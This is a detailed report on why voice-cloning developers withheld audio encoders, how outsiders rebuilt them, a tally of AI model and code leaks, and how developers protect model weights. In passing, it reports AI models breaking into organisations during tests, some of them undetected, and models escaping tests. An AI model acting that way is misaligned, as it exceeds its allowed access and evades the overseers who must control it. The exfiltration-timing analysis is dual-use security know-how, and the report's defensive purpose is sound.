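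ByteDance did not explain what the check involved. Its staff could probably recognise a famous politician, but would have had no obvious way to tell whether an unknown speaker had agreed. The company also planned to put the finished files at the same public link as its ready-made voices, so a voice that one user submitted would become available to everyone. This does little harm if the recording comes from a public research dataset, but a single mistake by the checkers would have released a private person's voice without their agreement.

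Kyutai became stricter about voice cloning as its release approached. In May 2025, when it presented its voice assistant Unmute, it planned to offer the cloning model "in a controlled way" (Kyutai, 2025). By 3 July it had decided not to release cloning directly, "to prevent abuse". It published its general audio encoder, Mimi, but held back a separate model that captures a speaker's voice from a 10-second sample. Kyutai wanted to ensure that people's voices were "only cloned consensually".

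In place of the cloning model, Kyutai supplied hundreds of voices, many from the speech datasets Expresso and VCTK. It also asked the public to donate voices anonymously to the collection. Donation secures consent better than ByteDance's queue, because Kyutai asked people for their own voices. It suits volunteers who are happy for strangers to use their voice, but not a company that wants a private voice for its own products.

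Kyutai considered this restriction a better safeguard than a watermark, which users of an open model can easily turn off and which had failed its early tests. Withholding the encoder is a stronger protection than relying on users to leave a watermark on. But a watermark serves a different purpose, because it helps people recognise a fake, whereas withholding the encoder is meant to stop anyone from making one.

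The restriction could do little to reduce the total amount of voice cloning, because Kyutai's own tests showed that other developers' models were already good at it. On English news articles, Kyutai TTS scored 77.1 for similarity to the original speaker, while CSM, a Sesame model that anyone could download, scored 82.5. Kyutai's model got fewer words wrong, 2.8% compared with 5.5% for CSM, but someone trying to fool a relative on the phone could tolerate a few wrong words or generate the sentence again.

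### Voxtral's small missing part

Mistral withheld the audio encoder but published nearly everything else, so its omission was the easiest to overlook. Mistral's *Speaking of Voxtral* (2026) describes a main network of 3.4 billion weights, a smaller one of 390 million, and an audio encoder and decoder that total 300 million. The encoder and decoder mirror each other, so the encoder probably has about 150 million weights, less than 4% of the whole system.

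The announcement offered "a model with several reference voices" as open weights, which is accurate but easy to misread. Mistral's technical paper presents cloning as one of the model's main strengths and reports that native speakers preferred its clones to those of an ElevenLabs model in 68.4% of comparisons. It also announces the release of the weights but does not mention that the encoder is missing, which some users presumably learned from an error message. SiliconANGLE's *Mistral releases an open-weights ‘speaking’ AI model with Voxtral TTS* (2026) described the model as open source and highly adaptable to new voices.

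Mistral's model card lists 20 preset voices but gives no reason for the missing encoder, and Mistral does not seem to have explained it elsewhere. It may have wanted to prevent abuse, to sell cloning as a service, or both. The service cost $0.016 per 1,000 characters at launch. Mistral says the public model inherited its licence, which bans commercial use, from the recordings behind the preset voices, so the ban may not be evidence of a business motive.

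The service can clone a voice from as little as two or three seconds of audio, according to Mistral's *Text to Speech*. Customers agree not to clone anyone without explicit consent, but according to Mistral's *Voices*, they need only an audio file and a name for the voice to create one. The documented steps do not include a spoken statement of consent like the one Microsoft requires for its personal voice service. Mistral may run checks that it does not describe, and it can trace and close an abusive account. Keeping the encoder on Mistral's servers makes misuse easier to investigate, but without a consent check it may not prevent the first fake.

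The service also saves the sample, which the customer can download later. Mistral therefore holds recordings of many people's voices that would otherwise have stayed on users' own computers. A break-in could expose them, as the breach at Mercor reportedly exposed recorded interviews.

### Replacements from outside

Some users objected from the start to ByteDance's decision to withhold the encoder. In *Request for Full Release of MegaTTS3*, a Hugging Face user called twpc argued that this conflicted with open-source principles, and that if ByteDance released the encoder, the community could find weaknesses and make the system more secure.

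That argument works for ordinary software, where attackers exploit mistakes that volunteers can fix. A voice encoder does harm when it works as intended, so having more people read its code would not make it safer. The user's point about research was stronger. Without the encoder, scientists could not fully reproduce ByteDance's results, and people developing detection software could not easily make test clones of many speakers. ByteDance's queue helped only as fast as its staff processed the recordings.

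Outsiders soon had an encoder anyway. In about July 2025, the Hugging Face user drbaph shared a complete copy of the model that included one, under the title *MegaTTS3-WaveVAE*. An enthusiast's web page, *MegaTTS 3 Voice Cloning*, credits another user with the unofficial encoder and describes the result as "by no means the best voice cloning solution", but good enough for some purposes.

This verdict is based on comparing the completed model with other cloning tools, not with ByteDance's original, so it doesn't show whether the replacement encoder made the clones worse or MegaTTS 3 was never the best choice. Only ByteDance could test this directly, by cloning the same speakers with both encoders and comparing the results.

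People later worked on the same problem for Voxtral, according to daily.dev's *A guide to voice cloning on Voxtral with a missing encoder*, a summary of a technical article. This is weaker evidence than a finished replacement that other people can use. It shows that Mistral's decision also prompted outsiders to look for a workaround, but not that they can match the clones from Mistral's own service.

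### Kyutai's change of course

In January 2026 Kyutai released Pocket TTS, which can clone a voice on the user's own computer. It has 100 million weights, about one-eighteenth as many as Kyutai TTS, and runs on an ordinary processor. Harvey (2026), in *Meet Pocket TTS*, reported that it needs five seconds of speech and reproduces the speaker's tone and accent, as well as the sound of the room and microphone. Users can save the encoded voice as a small file that loads quickly, so anyone with the model can make the kind of voice file that only Kyutai could make for its earlier model.

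Kyutai replaced the technical barrier with terms of use. A copy of Kyutai's *Pocket TTS* shows that users must log in to Hugging Face and accept conditions before they can download the model. The conditions ban impersonation, fraudulent calls and cloning without "explicit and lawful consent". Kyutai also offers a version without cloning that requires no login, so people who only want text read aloud can avoid the riskier one.

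The login step is easy to avoid. OpenEnsemble's *pocket-tts* offers the English cloning weights without it, while repeating the ban on misuse. Kyutai's licence allows people to redistribute the model, so this copy is not a leak. But Kyutai can no longer assume that it knows who has the model, or that every user has clicked to accept its terms.

Kyutai does not appear to have said why it changed its approach. Its closest explanation concerns a different model, which it trained on public data so that other researchers could make fair comparisons. That model can also clone voices, and Kyutai reported a similarity score of 74.9% for it, against 80.9% for the main Kyutai TTS model. Kyutai reasoned that the lower score was in line with existing systems such as CSM, so the model "seems safe" to release.

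By this reasoning, a new model adds little danger if people can already get something equally good, but whether they can depends on how the models are tested. In Kyutai's comparison of July 2025, CSM had scored higher than the main model, so the same argument would have justified releasing the main model's cloning part as well. A similarity score also doesn't measure other things that matter to a fraudster. Pocket TTS may not produce the closest likeness, but it runs faster than real time on a laptop, and a tool that needs no special equipment can reach many more people than a slightly better one that does.

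If Kyutai did reason this way about Pocket TTS, later events supported that reasoning. In the same month, Alibaba's Qwen team published Qwen3-TTS, a family of models that can clone a voice from three seconds of speech, according to Willison's *Qwen3-TTS Family is Now Open Sourced*. Kyutai nevertheless kept the restriction on its larger model. Its overview *Text-to-speech*, from spring 2026 or later, still invites people who want more voices for that model to donate their own.

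### What the developers gained

ByteDance gained a delay of about four months at most. During that time, ordinary downloaders could not use its model to clone the voice of a person of their choice, but they could use other models.

 ByteDance could have used the time to develop a detector or a consent check, but it does not seem to have announced either.

The omission also raised the skill needed for cloning, though mainly for the first person to solve the problem. Building a working encoder takes expertise in speech models, but once one person had shared an encoder, everyone else only had to download it. *MegaTTS3-WaveVAE*, a description of the completed package, advertises an automatic installer for Windows, and the web demo required only a recording and some text.

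It is harder to say whether withholding the encoder made the clones worse. The only public opinion of the replacement encoder for MegaTTS 3 is lukewarm, and nobody seems to have published a careful comparison for Voxtral. Developers should not rely on clones staying poor, because outsiders can keep improving a replacement encoder after its first release.

The developers lost few users by leaving out the encoder. Hugging Face recorded 150,981 downloads of Kyutai TTS in one month and 86,736 of Voxtral, although automated systems can inflate such figures. MegaTTS 3 had only 1,913, but it was an academic project that supported two languages. As with Microsoft's real-time model, many users apparently needed only a good preset voice. The best argument for leaving out the encoder is that even a few months' protection may be worthwhile if most users lose nothing.

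Mistral has since become more restrictive. When it launched Voxtral 3 on 20 October 2026, it released none of the new models for download, a first for the Voxtral range, according to Le Recul's *Voxtral 3* (2026). Its documentation for *Voxtral TTS* shows that eleven days later it marked the March model as deprecated and recommended the new one instead. Mistral did not present this as a response to the work on replacing its encoder, and its reasons could equally have been commercial. People could still clone voices on their own computers with other models. In *Mistral's new voice model stays on Mistral's servers*, Bartlett (2026) recommended a small Qwen3-TTS model whose weights take up 2.5 gigabytes.

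### Why an incomplete leak can still be dangerous

The MegaTTS 3 case suggests that if a company loses part of a voice system and correctly assures the public that the stolen files cannot clone anyone, that assurance could become false a few months later.

As with the incomplete models in the Fireworks AI breach, the danger depends on how hard the missing part is to rebuild. Someone who has everything except the encoder has the parts that cost the most to train, which in Voxtral's case make up more than 96% of the weights. Someone who has only the encoder can turn recordings into numbers, but can't produce speech without building or finding a compatible generator. A leak of everything but the encoder would therefore be much more serious than a leak of the encoder alone.

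ByteDance, Kyutai and Mistral each chose which part to withhold and could check that the published files did not contain it. In a theft, the intruder takes whatever is within reach, which might include an older copy of the encoder, notes on its design or its training code, any of which would make the missing part easier to replace. A vendor can reduce this risk by storing the encoder separately under different credentials, so that one stolen password does not give access to both the encoder and the rest of the model.

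Mistral now lets companies run Voxtral 3 on their own servers, with larger installations arranged through its sales team. If these copies include the encoder, a leak from one customer could give outsiders a complete cloning system, which the public release of Voxtral did not. One Mistral model, miqu, has already leaked through a customer.

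## How often leaks happen

Only four AI models, including Mistral's miqu, are publicly known to have had their complete weights leaked since the start of 2022. Others may have leaked undetected. There is no official register of leaks, and journalists use "leak" in headlines for everything from a stolen model to a shared password, so any count depends heavily on how a leak is defined.

### Eighteen incidents in five years

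An incident counts here if it took place between 1 January 2022 and 5 December 2026 and gave outsiders something a named company had meant to keep private. That could be a model, its code or technical documents, access to a service, or recordings of people's voices. There must also be public evidence, such as a court filing, a company statement or the files themselves. Accusations and criminals' own claims qualify but are described as unproven. Each incident is listed once, under the most serious loss it caused.

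| What outsiders got | Date | Company | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete weights | Aug 2022 | Stability AI | Stable Diffusion reportedly appears on 4chan before its planned release |
| Complete weights | Oct 2022 | Anlatan | An intruder takes NovelAI's image model and code |
| Complete weights | Mar 2023 | Meta | LLaMA spreads beyond approved researchers |
| Complete weights | Jan 2024 | Mistral | A customer's employee posts a compressed copy of miqu |
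| Partial weights | Oct 2026 | Fireworks AI | Criminals reach some customers' incomplete models |
| Code or documents | Feb 2022 | Yahoo | An engineer allegedly takes source code |
| Code or documents | Mar 2022 | Microsoft | Lapsus$ posts part of Cortana's code |
| Code or documents | May 2022 to May 2023 | Google | Linwei Ding uploads documents about AI data centres |
| Code or documents | Feb 2025 | Anthropic | An early version of Claude Code exposes its source code |
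| Code or documents | Jul 2025 | xAI | Xuechen Li allegedly copies confidential files |
| Code or documents | Nov 2025 | Suno | A hacker takes older source code and customer records |
| Code or documents | Mar 2026 | Anthropic | A later version of Claude Code exposes its source code |
| Code or documents | May 2026 | Mistral | Hackers claim to have about 450 code repositories |
| Access only | Jun 2024 | Rabbit | Outsiders get keys to services behind its R1 device |
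| Access only | Nov 2024 | OpenAI | Early testers open the video model Sora to the public for a few hours |
| Access only | Mar to Apr 2025 | xAI | A key to private models sits on GitHub |
| Access only | Apr 2026 | Anthropic | A Discord group uses Mythos |
| Voice data | Spring 2026 | Mercor | Extortionists reportedly obtain recorded interviews |

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) includes the Yahoo case in a list of insider thefts. Yahoo accuses the engineer, Qian Sang, of stealing hundreds of thousands of pages of code. The list also includes engineers accused of taking code for Tesla's Autopilot in 2019.

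In 2025, an xAI employee exposed a private key by putting it in a GitHub repository. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2025), anyone who found the key could have used it for two months to send requests to private xAI models, some apparently made to work with internal data from SpaceX, Tesla and Twitter.

Some rows could belong in a more serious category. For example, Fortune (2026) mentions unconfirmed reports that the Mercor attackers may also have accessed customers' datasets and details of their secret AI projects.

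These rules leave out models that developers published on purpose, including VibeVoice and MegaTTS 3. They also leave out distillation. US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

The table also excludes security tests that end with a report to the company. In September 2026 the startup Hacktron AI revealed that it had used Claude to help exploit flaws at OpenAI, take over employees' accounts and reach an internal code repository. OpenAI paid it $6,500 (Waqas, 2026, *Cybersecurity Startup Uses Claude AI to Hack OpenAI, Earns $6,500 Bug Bounty*). A criminal who found the same route first could have caused a leak that would count.

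The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. The miqu leak is consistent with this because an authorized customer passed the model on, and the same may be true of LLaMA. NovelAI is harder to reconcile with the claim because its weights leaked after a break-in. The claim holds if it covers only leading general-purpose models, the report's subject.

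### Have voice-cloning vendors lost their models?

No known public report describes ElevenLabs losing its core model or source code, though a leak could have gone unreported. ThreatCluster's *ElevenLabs*, a page that gathers security news about the company, lists it among AI firms that exposed credentials on GitHub. The page also covers a US senator's questions about voice-cloning fraud, which concern how customers use the service, not leaks.

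An outsider can also reach a vendor's service through a customer's mistake. Rabbit's R1, a pocket AI assistant, used ElevenLabs to speak. Exposed API keys gave outsiders access to data and some control over the device's answers, according to the OECD's *Security Breach in Rabbit R1 AI Device Exposes User Data* (2024). TechRadar's *Rabbit reveals data breach was caused by employee leaking API keys* reports that Rabbit blamed an employee for passing the keys to a group of activist hackers and denied that the group had its source code. The leak did not give anyone a copy of ElevenLabs' model.

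The ElevenLabs result can't be extended to Resemble AI, Respeecher, PlayHT, Cartesia, Hume, Fish Audio or MiniMax. Each company would need its own search of court records, breach databases and security news.

The closest thing to a counterexample involves Mistral, which began selling voice cloning in March 2026. Two months later, a group called TeamPCP offered about 5 gigabytes of Mistral's internal code for $25,000. According to TechRadar, the group promised to sell to only one buyer and threatened to publish everything if nobody paid within a week. The group had spread password-stealing malware through TanStack, a popular collection of free software for building websites.

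Mistral AI's security notice, *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026), traces the company's involvement in the attack to one developer's device and reports no effect on its wider infrastructure. It does not mention stolen repositories. Mistral separately acknowledged that the attackers had accessed a code management system, but said they had not reached its core repositories.

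Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* lists 24 of the repositories that TeamPCP advertised. They include software for fine-tuning and running models, but none of the names plainly refers to speech. About 95% of the claimed repositories are unnamed, and the group's post offered no files that could prove it had any of the repositories.

The 5-gigabyte archive was too small to hold the published Voxtral weights, which take up about 8 gigabytes, unless someone had compressed them heavily. There is no evidence that it contained the voice encoder that Mistral withheld, though the encoder would have fitted easily. It probably has about 150 million weights, which at two bytes each would take up only 0.3 gigabytes.

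Part of the source code for Cortana, Microsoft's voice assistant, leaked in 2022. Microsoft also sells cloned voices, but Cortana had its own fixed voice, so this doesn't count as a leak of a voice-cloning system.

### What such small numbers can prove

Suppose that leaks happen independently and at a steady average rate. If the average for a period is m, the probability of exactly k leaks is

P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

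For a count of four leaks, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number is 1.09 to 10.24. This interval is the usual way to show how much chance could have affected a count. The chance of four or more leaks would be less than 2.5% if the expected number were below 1.09, as would the chance of four or fewer if it were above 10.24. If the four leaks had occurred over four years, the rate would be between 0.3 and 2.6 a year.

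The table covers 4.9 years, which lowers the range to between 0.2 and 2.1 leaks a year. Complete models might leak as often as every six months or as rarely as every four and a half years, and four cases are too few to narrow that range.

All four leaks of complete weights fell in the first 25 months of a 59-month period. If the rate had stayed constant, the chance of this would be (25/59)⁴, or about 3%. This suggests that something changed after January 2024, although a pattern noticed only after seeing the data deserves some suspicion. Developers may have improved their security, good open-weight models may have made leaked ones less worth sharing, or thieves may have become better at keeping their thefts secret.

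A record with no leaks is even weaker evidence. If m is the expected number of leaks, the probability of seeing none is e^(−m), which falls to 5% when m is about 3. ElevenLabs opened its service to the public in January 2023, nearly four years ago, so its clean record is compatible with a rate of up to about 0.75 leaks a year, or one every 16 months. If only half of all leaks became public, the limit would double to 1.5 a year.

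The estimated rate can depend as much on which cases are counted as on chance. The table lists eight losses of code or documents, which gives a range of 0.7 to 3.2 a year. Only four are confirmed losses of source code: one at Microsoft, one at Suno and two at Anthropic. The Yahoo and xAI cases are accusations, the Mistral files are unverified, and Ding took documents about hardware and software. Counting only the confirmed code leaks lowers the range to between 0.2 and 2.1 a year.

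The calculation also assumes that one leak does not make another more likely, but a single attack can hit many companies. The Shai-Hulud worm got into Suno, a related worm affected Mistral, and the LiteLLM attack hit many companies besides Mercor. Leaks probably come in clusters, so the true uncertainty is larger than these ranges show.

### Hidden leaks and inflated counts

Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. Two of the organisations told Anthropic that they had not detected the activity, according to PBS. Three cases are far too few to estimate how often companies miss an intruder, but they show that a company can honestly report no breaches even though it has had one.

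Hugging Face detected a similar intrusion, by OpenAI's models. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company analysed the attack with an open-weight model on its own computers, which kept the attackers' data and any stolen credentials from leaving its systems.

Other cases stay private because everyone involved prefers silence. TeamPCP offered to sell Mistral its files back, and a company that accepts such an offer has little reason to announce it. An employer that catches a departing engineer with confidential files may take them back without suing. The cases against Ding and Li became public because prosecutors charged Ding and xAI sued Li.

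Even when companies disclose an incident, they can take months to do so. The public learned of Suno's breach almost eight months after it happened, and Have I Been Pwned added it to its database only on 20 July 2026 (*Suno Data Breach*, 2026). The delay was longer at OpenAI. A hacker got into an internal forum where employees discussed the company's technology in early 2023, and the public learned of this from The New York Times in July 2024. If delays of eight months are common, many leaks since the spring of 2026 are not yet public.

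First reports can also understate the damage. Fireworks initially said it had found no unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets, but in November it confirmed that attackers had reached both, according to the Taiwanese news report *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026). According to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), the data that Fireworks first reported to Notion, a customer, on 2 November turned out to be artificial test data. Notion did not receive the final list of affected files until 8 November, so anyone who classified the incident on 2 November would have misclassified it.

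Some published figures are too high. Tech.co's *Study* reported that OpenAI had suffered 1,140 breaches. The number came from a security index based on scans of companies' internet-facing systems and the reputation of their web addresses. Such scans can find weaknesses, but they usually can't show that anyone took a model or its code.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news about AI incidents and summarises it with AI. The headline of one entry, *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026), calls distillation "model theft", but the entry itself describes an accusation that the companies extracted abilities through a network of accounts. *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026), another entry, presents TeamPCP's unverified claim as fact.

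Counting news reports would inflate the total further. In March 2026, the public AI Incident Database had 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents, or about four per incident, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The database can also miss leaks. It defines an incident as an alleged harm or near-harm involving an AI system, so a stolen model with no known misuse may not qualify.

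### What developers have to report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Stolen weights count as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or injury, so developers do not have to report other thefts of weights under this rule.

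The reports are also confidential, but the office will publish anonymised summaries each year, starting in 2027. When KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, covered AI models that had escaped from tests, it noted that no law in force required developers to disclose such events publicly. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had done so.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to an office that the state is setting up in its Department of Financial Services. The version that legislators passed in 2025 covered the theft or accidental release of model weights when there was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if no harm had occurred. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law, and these changes may narrow the duty to report leaks.

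The European Union's AI Act goes further, requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay, and to national authorities where appropriate. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice agreed to send a first report within five days of learning about a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which someone copies the weights. These reports don't have to be public either.

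Most specialist voice models are far too small for any of these rules. A common estimate of the calculations needed for training is six times the number of weights times the number of items the model processes. For a speech model with 4 billion weights and 12.5 frames per second, reaching the EU threshold would take

10²⁵ / (6 × 4 × 10⁹ × 12.5) ≈ 3.3 × 10¹³ seconds

of audio, or about a million years. California's threshold would take ten million. A speech feature built into a much larger general-purpose model could still fall under the rules, but a company that makes only voice models could probably lose one without having to tell any of these regulators.

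A company has clearer duties when it loses customers' voice recordings than when it loses a voice-cloning model. If recordings are lost, EU data protection law generally requires the company to notify the national regulator within 72 hours, and to tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. The public is therefore more likely to hear about stolen recordings than about a stolen model.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025), China requires companies that offer deepfake services to remove illegal content, keep records and promptly inform the authorities. These duties concern what people generate with a service, so the authorities would not learn through them that someone had stolen the model behind it.

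Companies listed on US stock exchanges must also disclose cyberattacks that they consider important to investors, and describe their main risks every year. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares such risk disclosures with 1,901 AI incidents. It quotes a company's warning that its AI work could lead to the "compromise of valuable intellectual property including source code, model weights, and other assets". A company could give this warning whether or not any of its models had ever been stolen or leaked.

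### Exposed keys are much more common

Leaked passwords and keys are easier to count because anyone can search public code for them. Shay Berkovich and Rami McCarthy of the security company Wiz did this for the Forbes AI 50, a list of prominent private AI companies (SecureWorld, *Two-Thirds of Leading AI Companies Leaking Secrets on GitHub, Report Finds*, 2025). Wiz's *Exposure Report* found verified leaks of keys or similar credentials at 65% of the companies it analysed.

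The researchers searched beyond the companies' main GitHub pages. A developer who deletes a key from a file may leave it in the file's history, so they checked old versions, deleted copies and the logs of automated tasks. They also identified employees and contributors, partly through their accounts on other sites, and searched those people's personal repositories. They looked for types of AI-related keys that ordinary scanning software often misses.

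Leaks occurred even at companies that seemed to have little to find, including one with no public repositories and only 14 members on GitHub. The researchers found nothing at another company with 60 public repositories and 28 members. They had assumed at the start that any AI company with a large enough presence on GitHub "DEFINITELY" had exposed keys, but conceded at the end that they had not found them everywhere.

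Wiz left out a few companies with no presence on GitHub, so its 65% figure probably represents about 30 companies. Because the search covered years of old code, the figure is not an annual rate and can't be compared directly with the rates for stolen models. The list also excludes large public companies such as Google and Microsoft. Wiz sells security products, so it benefits from alarming results, though it described its method in detail.

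One of the leaks was at ElevenLabs, where Wiz found an enterprise-level key in a plain-text settings file of a kind developers use to connect AI assistants to other software. ElevenLabs fixed the problem promptly. An intruder can use such a key to generate speech, view account information and run up charges until someone cancels it, according to *ElevenLabs API Key*, a RedHunt Labs guide for security teams.

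At an unnamed company, Wiz found a Hugging Face access token, which works like a password, in a deleted copy of a repository. The token gave access to about 1,000 private models. If it allowed downloads, as such tokens usually do, anyone who found it could have taken the weights. A single undetected download could have leaked more models than all the known cases combined. Wiz also found keys that exposed the training data for many private models. The table omits this case because the company is anonymous and nobody has shown that an outsider other than Wiz used the token.

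Some exposures last because nobody at the company reads the warning. Almost half of the warnings Wiz sent either didn't reach the company or got no reply.

Recent attacks on companies' accounts show that criminals are looking for these keys. In 2026, Google's investigators responded to several cases of LLMjacking at companies in finance, retail, technology and transport. Greig reports that some groups now specialise in breaking in and leave the resale to others. According to PointGuard AI's *AI Security Incident Tracker*, in October attackers used stolen credentials to publish a malicious version of LiteLLM, which probably stole keys for AI services from the computers that ran it.

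## How developers protect weights and code

Nobody can recall a stolen copy of a model, so a developer has to stop a thief before the weights leave its systems. The defences it needs depend on the thief, who could be anyone from a teenager trying leaked passwords to a foreign intelligence service.

### RAND's five security levels

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues divided attackers into five classes according to what they can put into a single operation:

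| Class | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | 1 | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | 1 | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gang, or an insider | 10 | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hacking agency on a routine operation | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | One of the most capable states, on a top-priority operation | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion |

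Each class of attacker has a matching security level. A developer at Security Level 3 (SL3), for example, could probably stop attackers in the first three classes. The report identifies 38 ways to steal weights and estimates which attackers could carry out each one, according to Irregular's summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*. Irregular is a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

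In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues supplemented these levels with a parallel set of five for research know-how and found 44 ways to steal it.

Other groups are turning the levels into standards for data centres. The agenda for a July 2026 workshop held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) lists talks on a RAND standard for SL3 and on new requirements for SL5. Planners working on SL5 are starting with buildings and hardware, which companies have to order years ahead. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a design for running finished models at SL5. The design relies partly on data diodes, which let data through in only one direction.

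### Which measure stops which loss

| Measure | Loss it can prevent | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer people with access | Theft through an ordinary employee's account | Theft by those who still need access |
| Two-person approval | Theft by one insider, or with one stolen login | Two people working together, or a careless approver |
| Hardware-protected computation | Theft by someone who controls the machine | Flaws in the chip or in approved software |
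| Limits on outgoing data | Fast copying of large files over the network | Small files, slow copying and memory sticks |
| Monitoring | Theft that continues for weeks or months | Theft that ends before anyone reacts |
| Release checks | Accidental publication | Deliberate theft |
| Key scanning | Use of keys left in code | Keys that malware steals from a computer |
| Supplier rules | Some losses through contractors and outside software | Suppliers that ignore the rules |

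Most employees can work with a model without having its files. In October 2024 Anthropic said it planned to give researchers tools that run a model without direct access to the weights. An employee who needed the files would have to give a reason, confirm their identity with a physical security key and get a colleague's approval, and the access would be temporary. These controls work only if the weights stay in a few places. According to *Security*, a May 2025 talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, developers still sometimes kept weights on researchers' laptops.

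Hardware-protected computation, also called confidential computing, is meant to protect weights even from the people who run the machine. The developer encrypts the stored weights. Before a computer can use them, its chip sends a signed statement of what software it is running. If the software is on the developer's approved list, a separate server sends the decryption key, and the chip decrypts the weights in a part of its memory that other programs cannot read. A cloud company employee who copied the stored file would get only encrypted data. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, calls for more research on side-channel attacks, in which an attacker works out a chip's secrets from clues such as its power use.

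Key scanning works best before code leaves the developer's computer. A scanner can block an upload that contains what looks like a key, but a company also has to search old versions and deleted copies, where Wiz found many of its examples. Other rules limit the damage from keys the scanner misses. Anthropic makes staff with powerful cloud accounts log in again every hour and rejects sensitive operations from outside approved networks, so a thief who copied such a login to their own computer would have little use for it.

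Before publishing a program, developers can run a simple script that compares the package with a list of permitted files and blocks the release if it finds anything else. This check would have caught the 59.8-megabyte file that exposed Claude Code's source code.

Supplier rules can limit what contractors receive and what their access keys can open. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's analysis, describes an incident that is probably the access to Mythos that Bloomberg reported. Contractors exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to get a key that could be used to access Mythos for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. The company could have reduced the damage by limiting the key to the models the contractors needed.

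Monitoring depends on someone noticing the right record. Google had logs of Linwei Ding's uploads but failed to notice them for 19 months. Decoys can help, and Anthropic's 2024 plans included fake model weights that would trigger an alarm when someone accessed them. Since employees have no reason to open a decoy, the alarm should rarely go off by mistake.

### How long it takes to copy a model

A limit on outgoing data gives a developer time to notice a theft. The copying time is the size of the file divided by the speed of the connection. Suppose a company limits outgoing traffic to 100 megabits, or 10⁸ bits, per second. A language model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte:

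8 × 10¹² bits / 10⁸ bits per second = 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours

A speech model with 4 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 8 gigabytes:

6.4 × 10¹⁰ bits / 10⁸ bits per second = 640 seconds, or about 11 minutes

A security team has a reasonable chance of stopping a transfer that takes most of a day, but it would struggle to notice an alert, investigate it and cut the connection in 11 minutes. A thief could also shorten these times to about 11 hours and less than 3 minutes by quantising the weights to half a byte each before sending them.

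A voice company could stretch the copying time to 22 hours by lowering the limit to 0.8 megabits per second, but it also has to send speech to its customers. Compressed speech takes roughly 64 kilobits per second, so about a dozen simultaneous listeners would use up that limit.

Text takes far less data than speech. A chatbot that writes 50 word fragments per second sends about 200 bytes per second, so one conversation would take nearly 160 years to send a terabyte. A single stream of speech sends 8 gigabytes in about 12 days, and a thousand simultaneous streams send that much in 17 minutes. The theft of a large language model should therefore stand out from normal traffic, while the theft of a voice model could be hidden in it.

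A voice company could narrow this gap by sending only encoded frames out of its most secure system and turning them into sound elsewhere. Voxtral's frames contain about 2,140 bits per second of speech, one-thirtieth as much as the compressed audio. Together, a thousand customers would need more than eight hours to receive 8 gigabytes. But the decoder would have to sit outside the secure system, where it would be easier to steal.

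Even for a language model, a limit on transfer speed only delays theft. A thief who sent 1 megabit per second could copy a one-terabyte model in about three months. Voice models are smaller, so their developers should rely more on restricting who can open the file. Two-person approval and decoys work equally well for a file of any size.

### What the largest developers have promised

Anthropic protects its most capable models under a standard it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which is separate from RAND's scale. The company aims to stop most criminals, activists and corporate spies from stealing weights. Its February 2026 risk report lists ten controls, including limits on outgoing data, two-person approval and a rule that employees' devices can run only approved software.

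The ASL-3 standard excludes state hackers who specifically target Anthropic, and about ten other groups with similar resources. It also excludes "sophisticated insiders", which Anthropic defines to include anyone who has lasting access to the systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. Many ordinary engineers could fit this description. RAND's third class includes insiders, so ASL-3 is weaker than SL3 in this respect.

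Until May 2025 the exclusion was narrower, covering only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic described the change as a minor revision, but made it eight days before it first applied ASL-3 to a model. Two-person approval and monitoring, the two controls that matter most against insiders, remain in place, but Anthropic no longer promises that they will be enough.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It recommends that the industry adopt roughly SL4 security for AI systems that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, and for those that could automate or greatly speed up AI research. Anthropic won't commit to this level on its own, arguing that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least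 careful developers would set the pace.

This argument is stronger for pausing development than for protecting weights. A developer that pauses may fall behind its rivals, whereas one that prevents a theft keeps its lead. Still, a company acting alone may spend too little on security, because it pays for the security itself while much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on other people.

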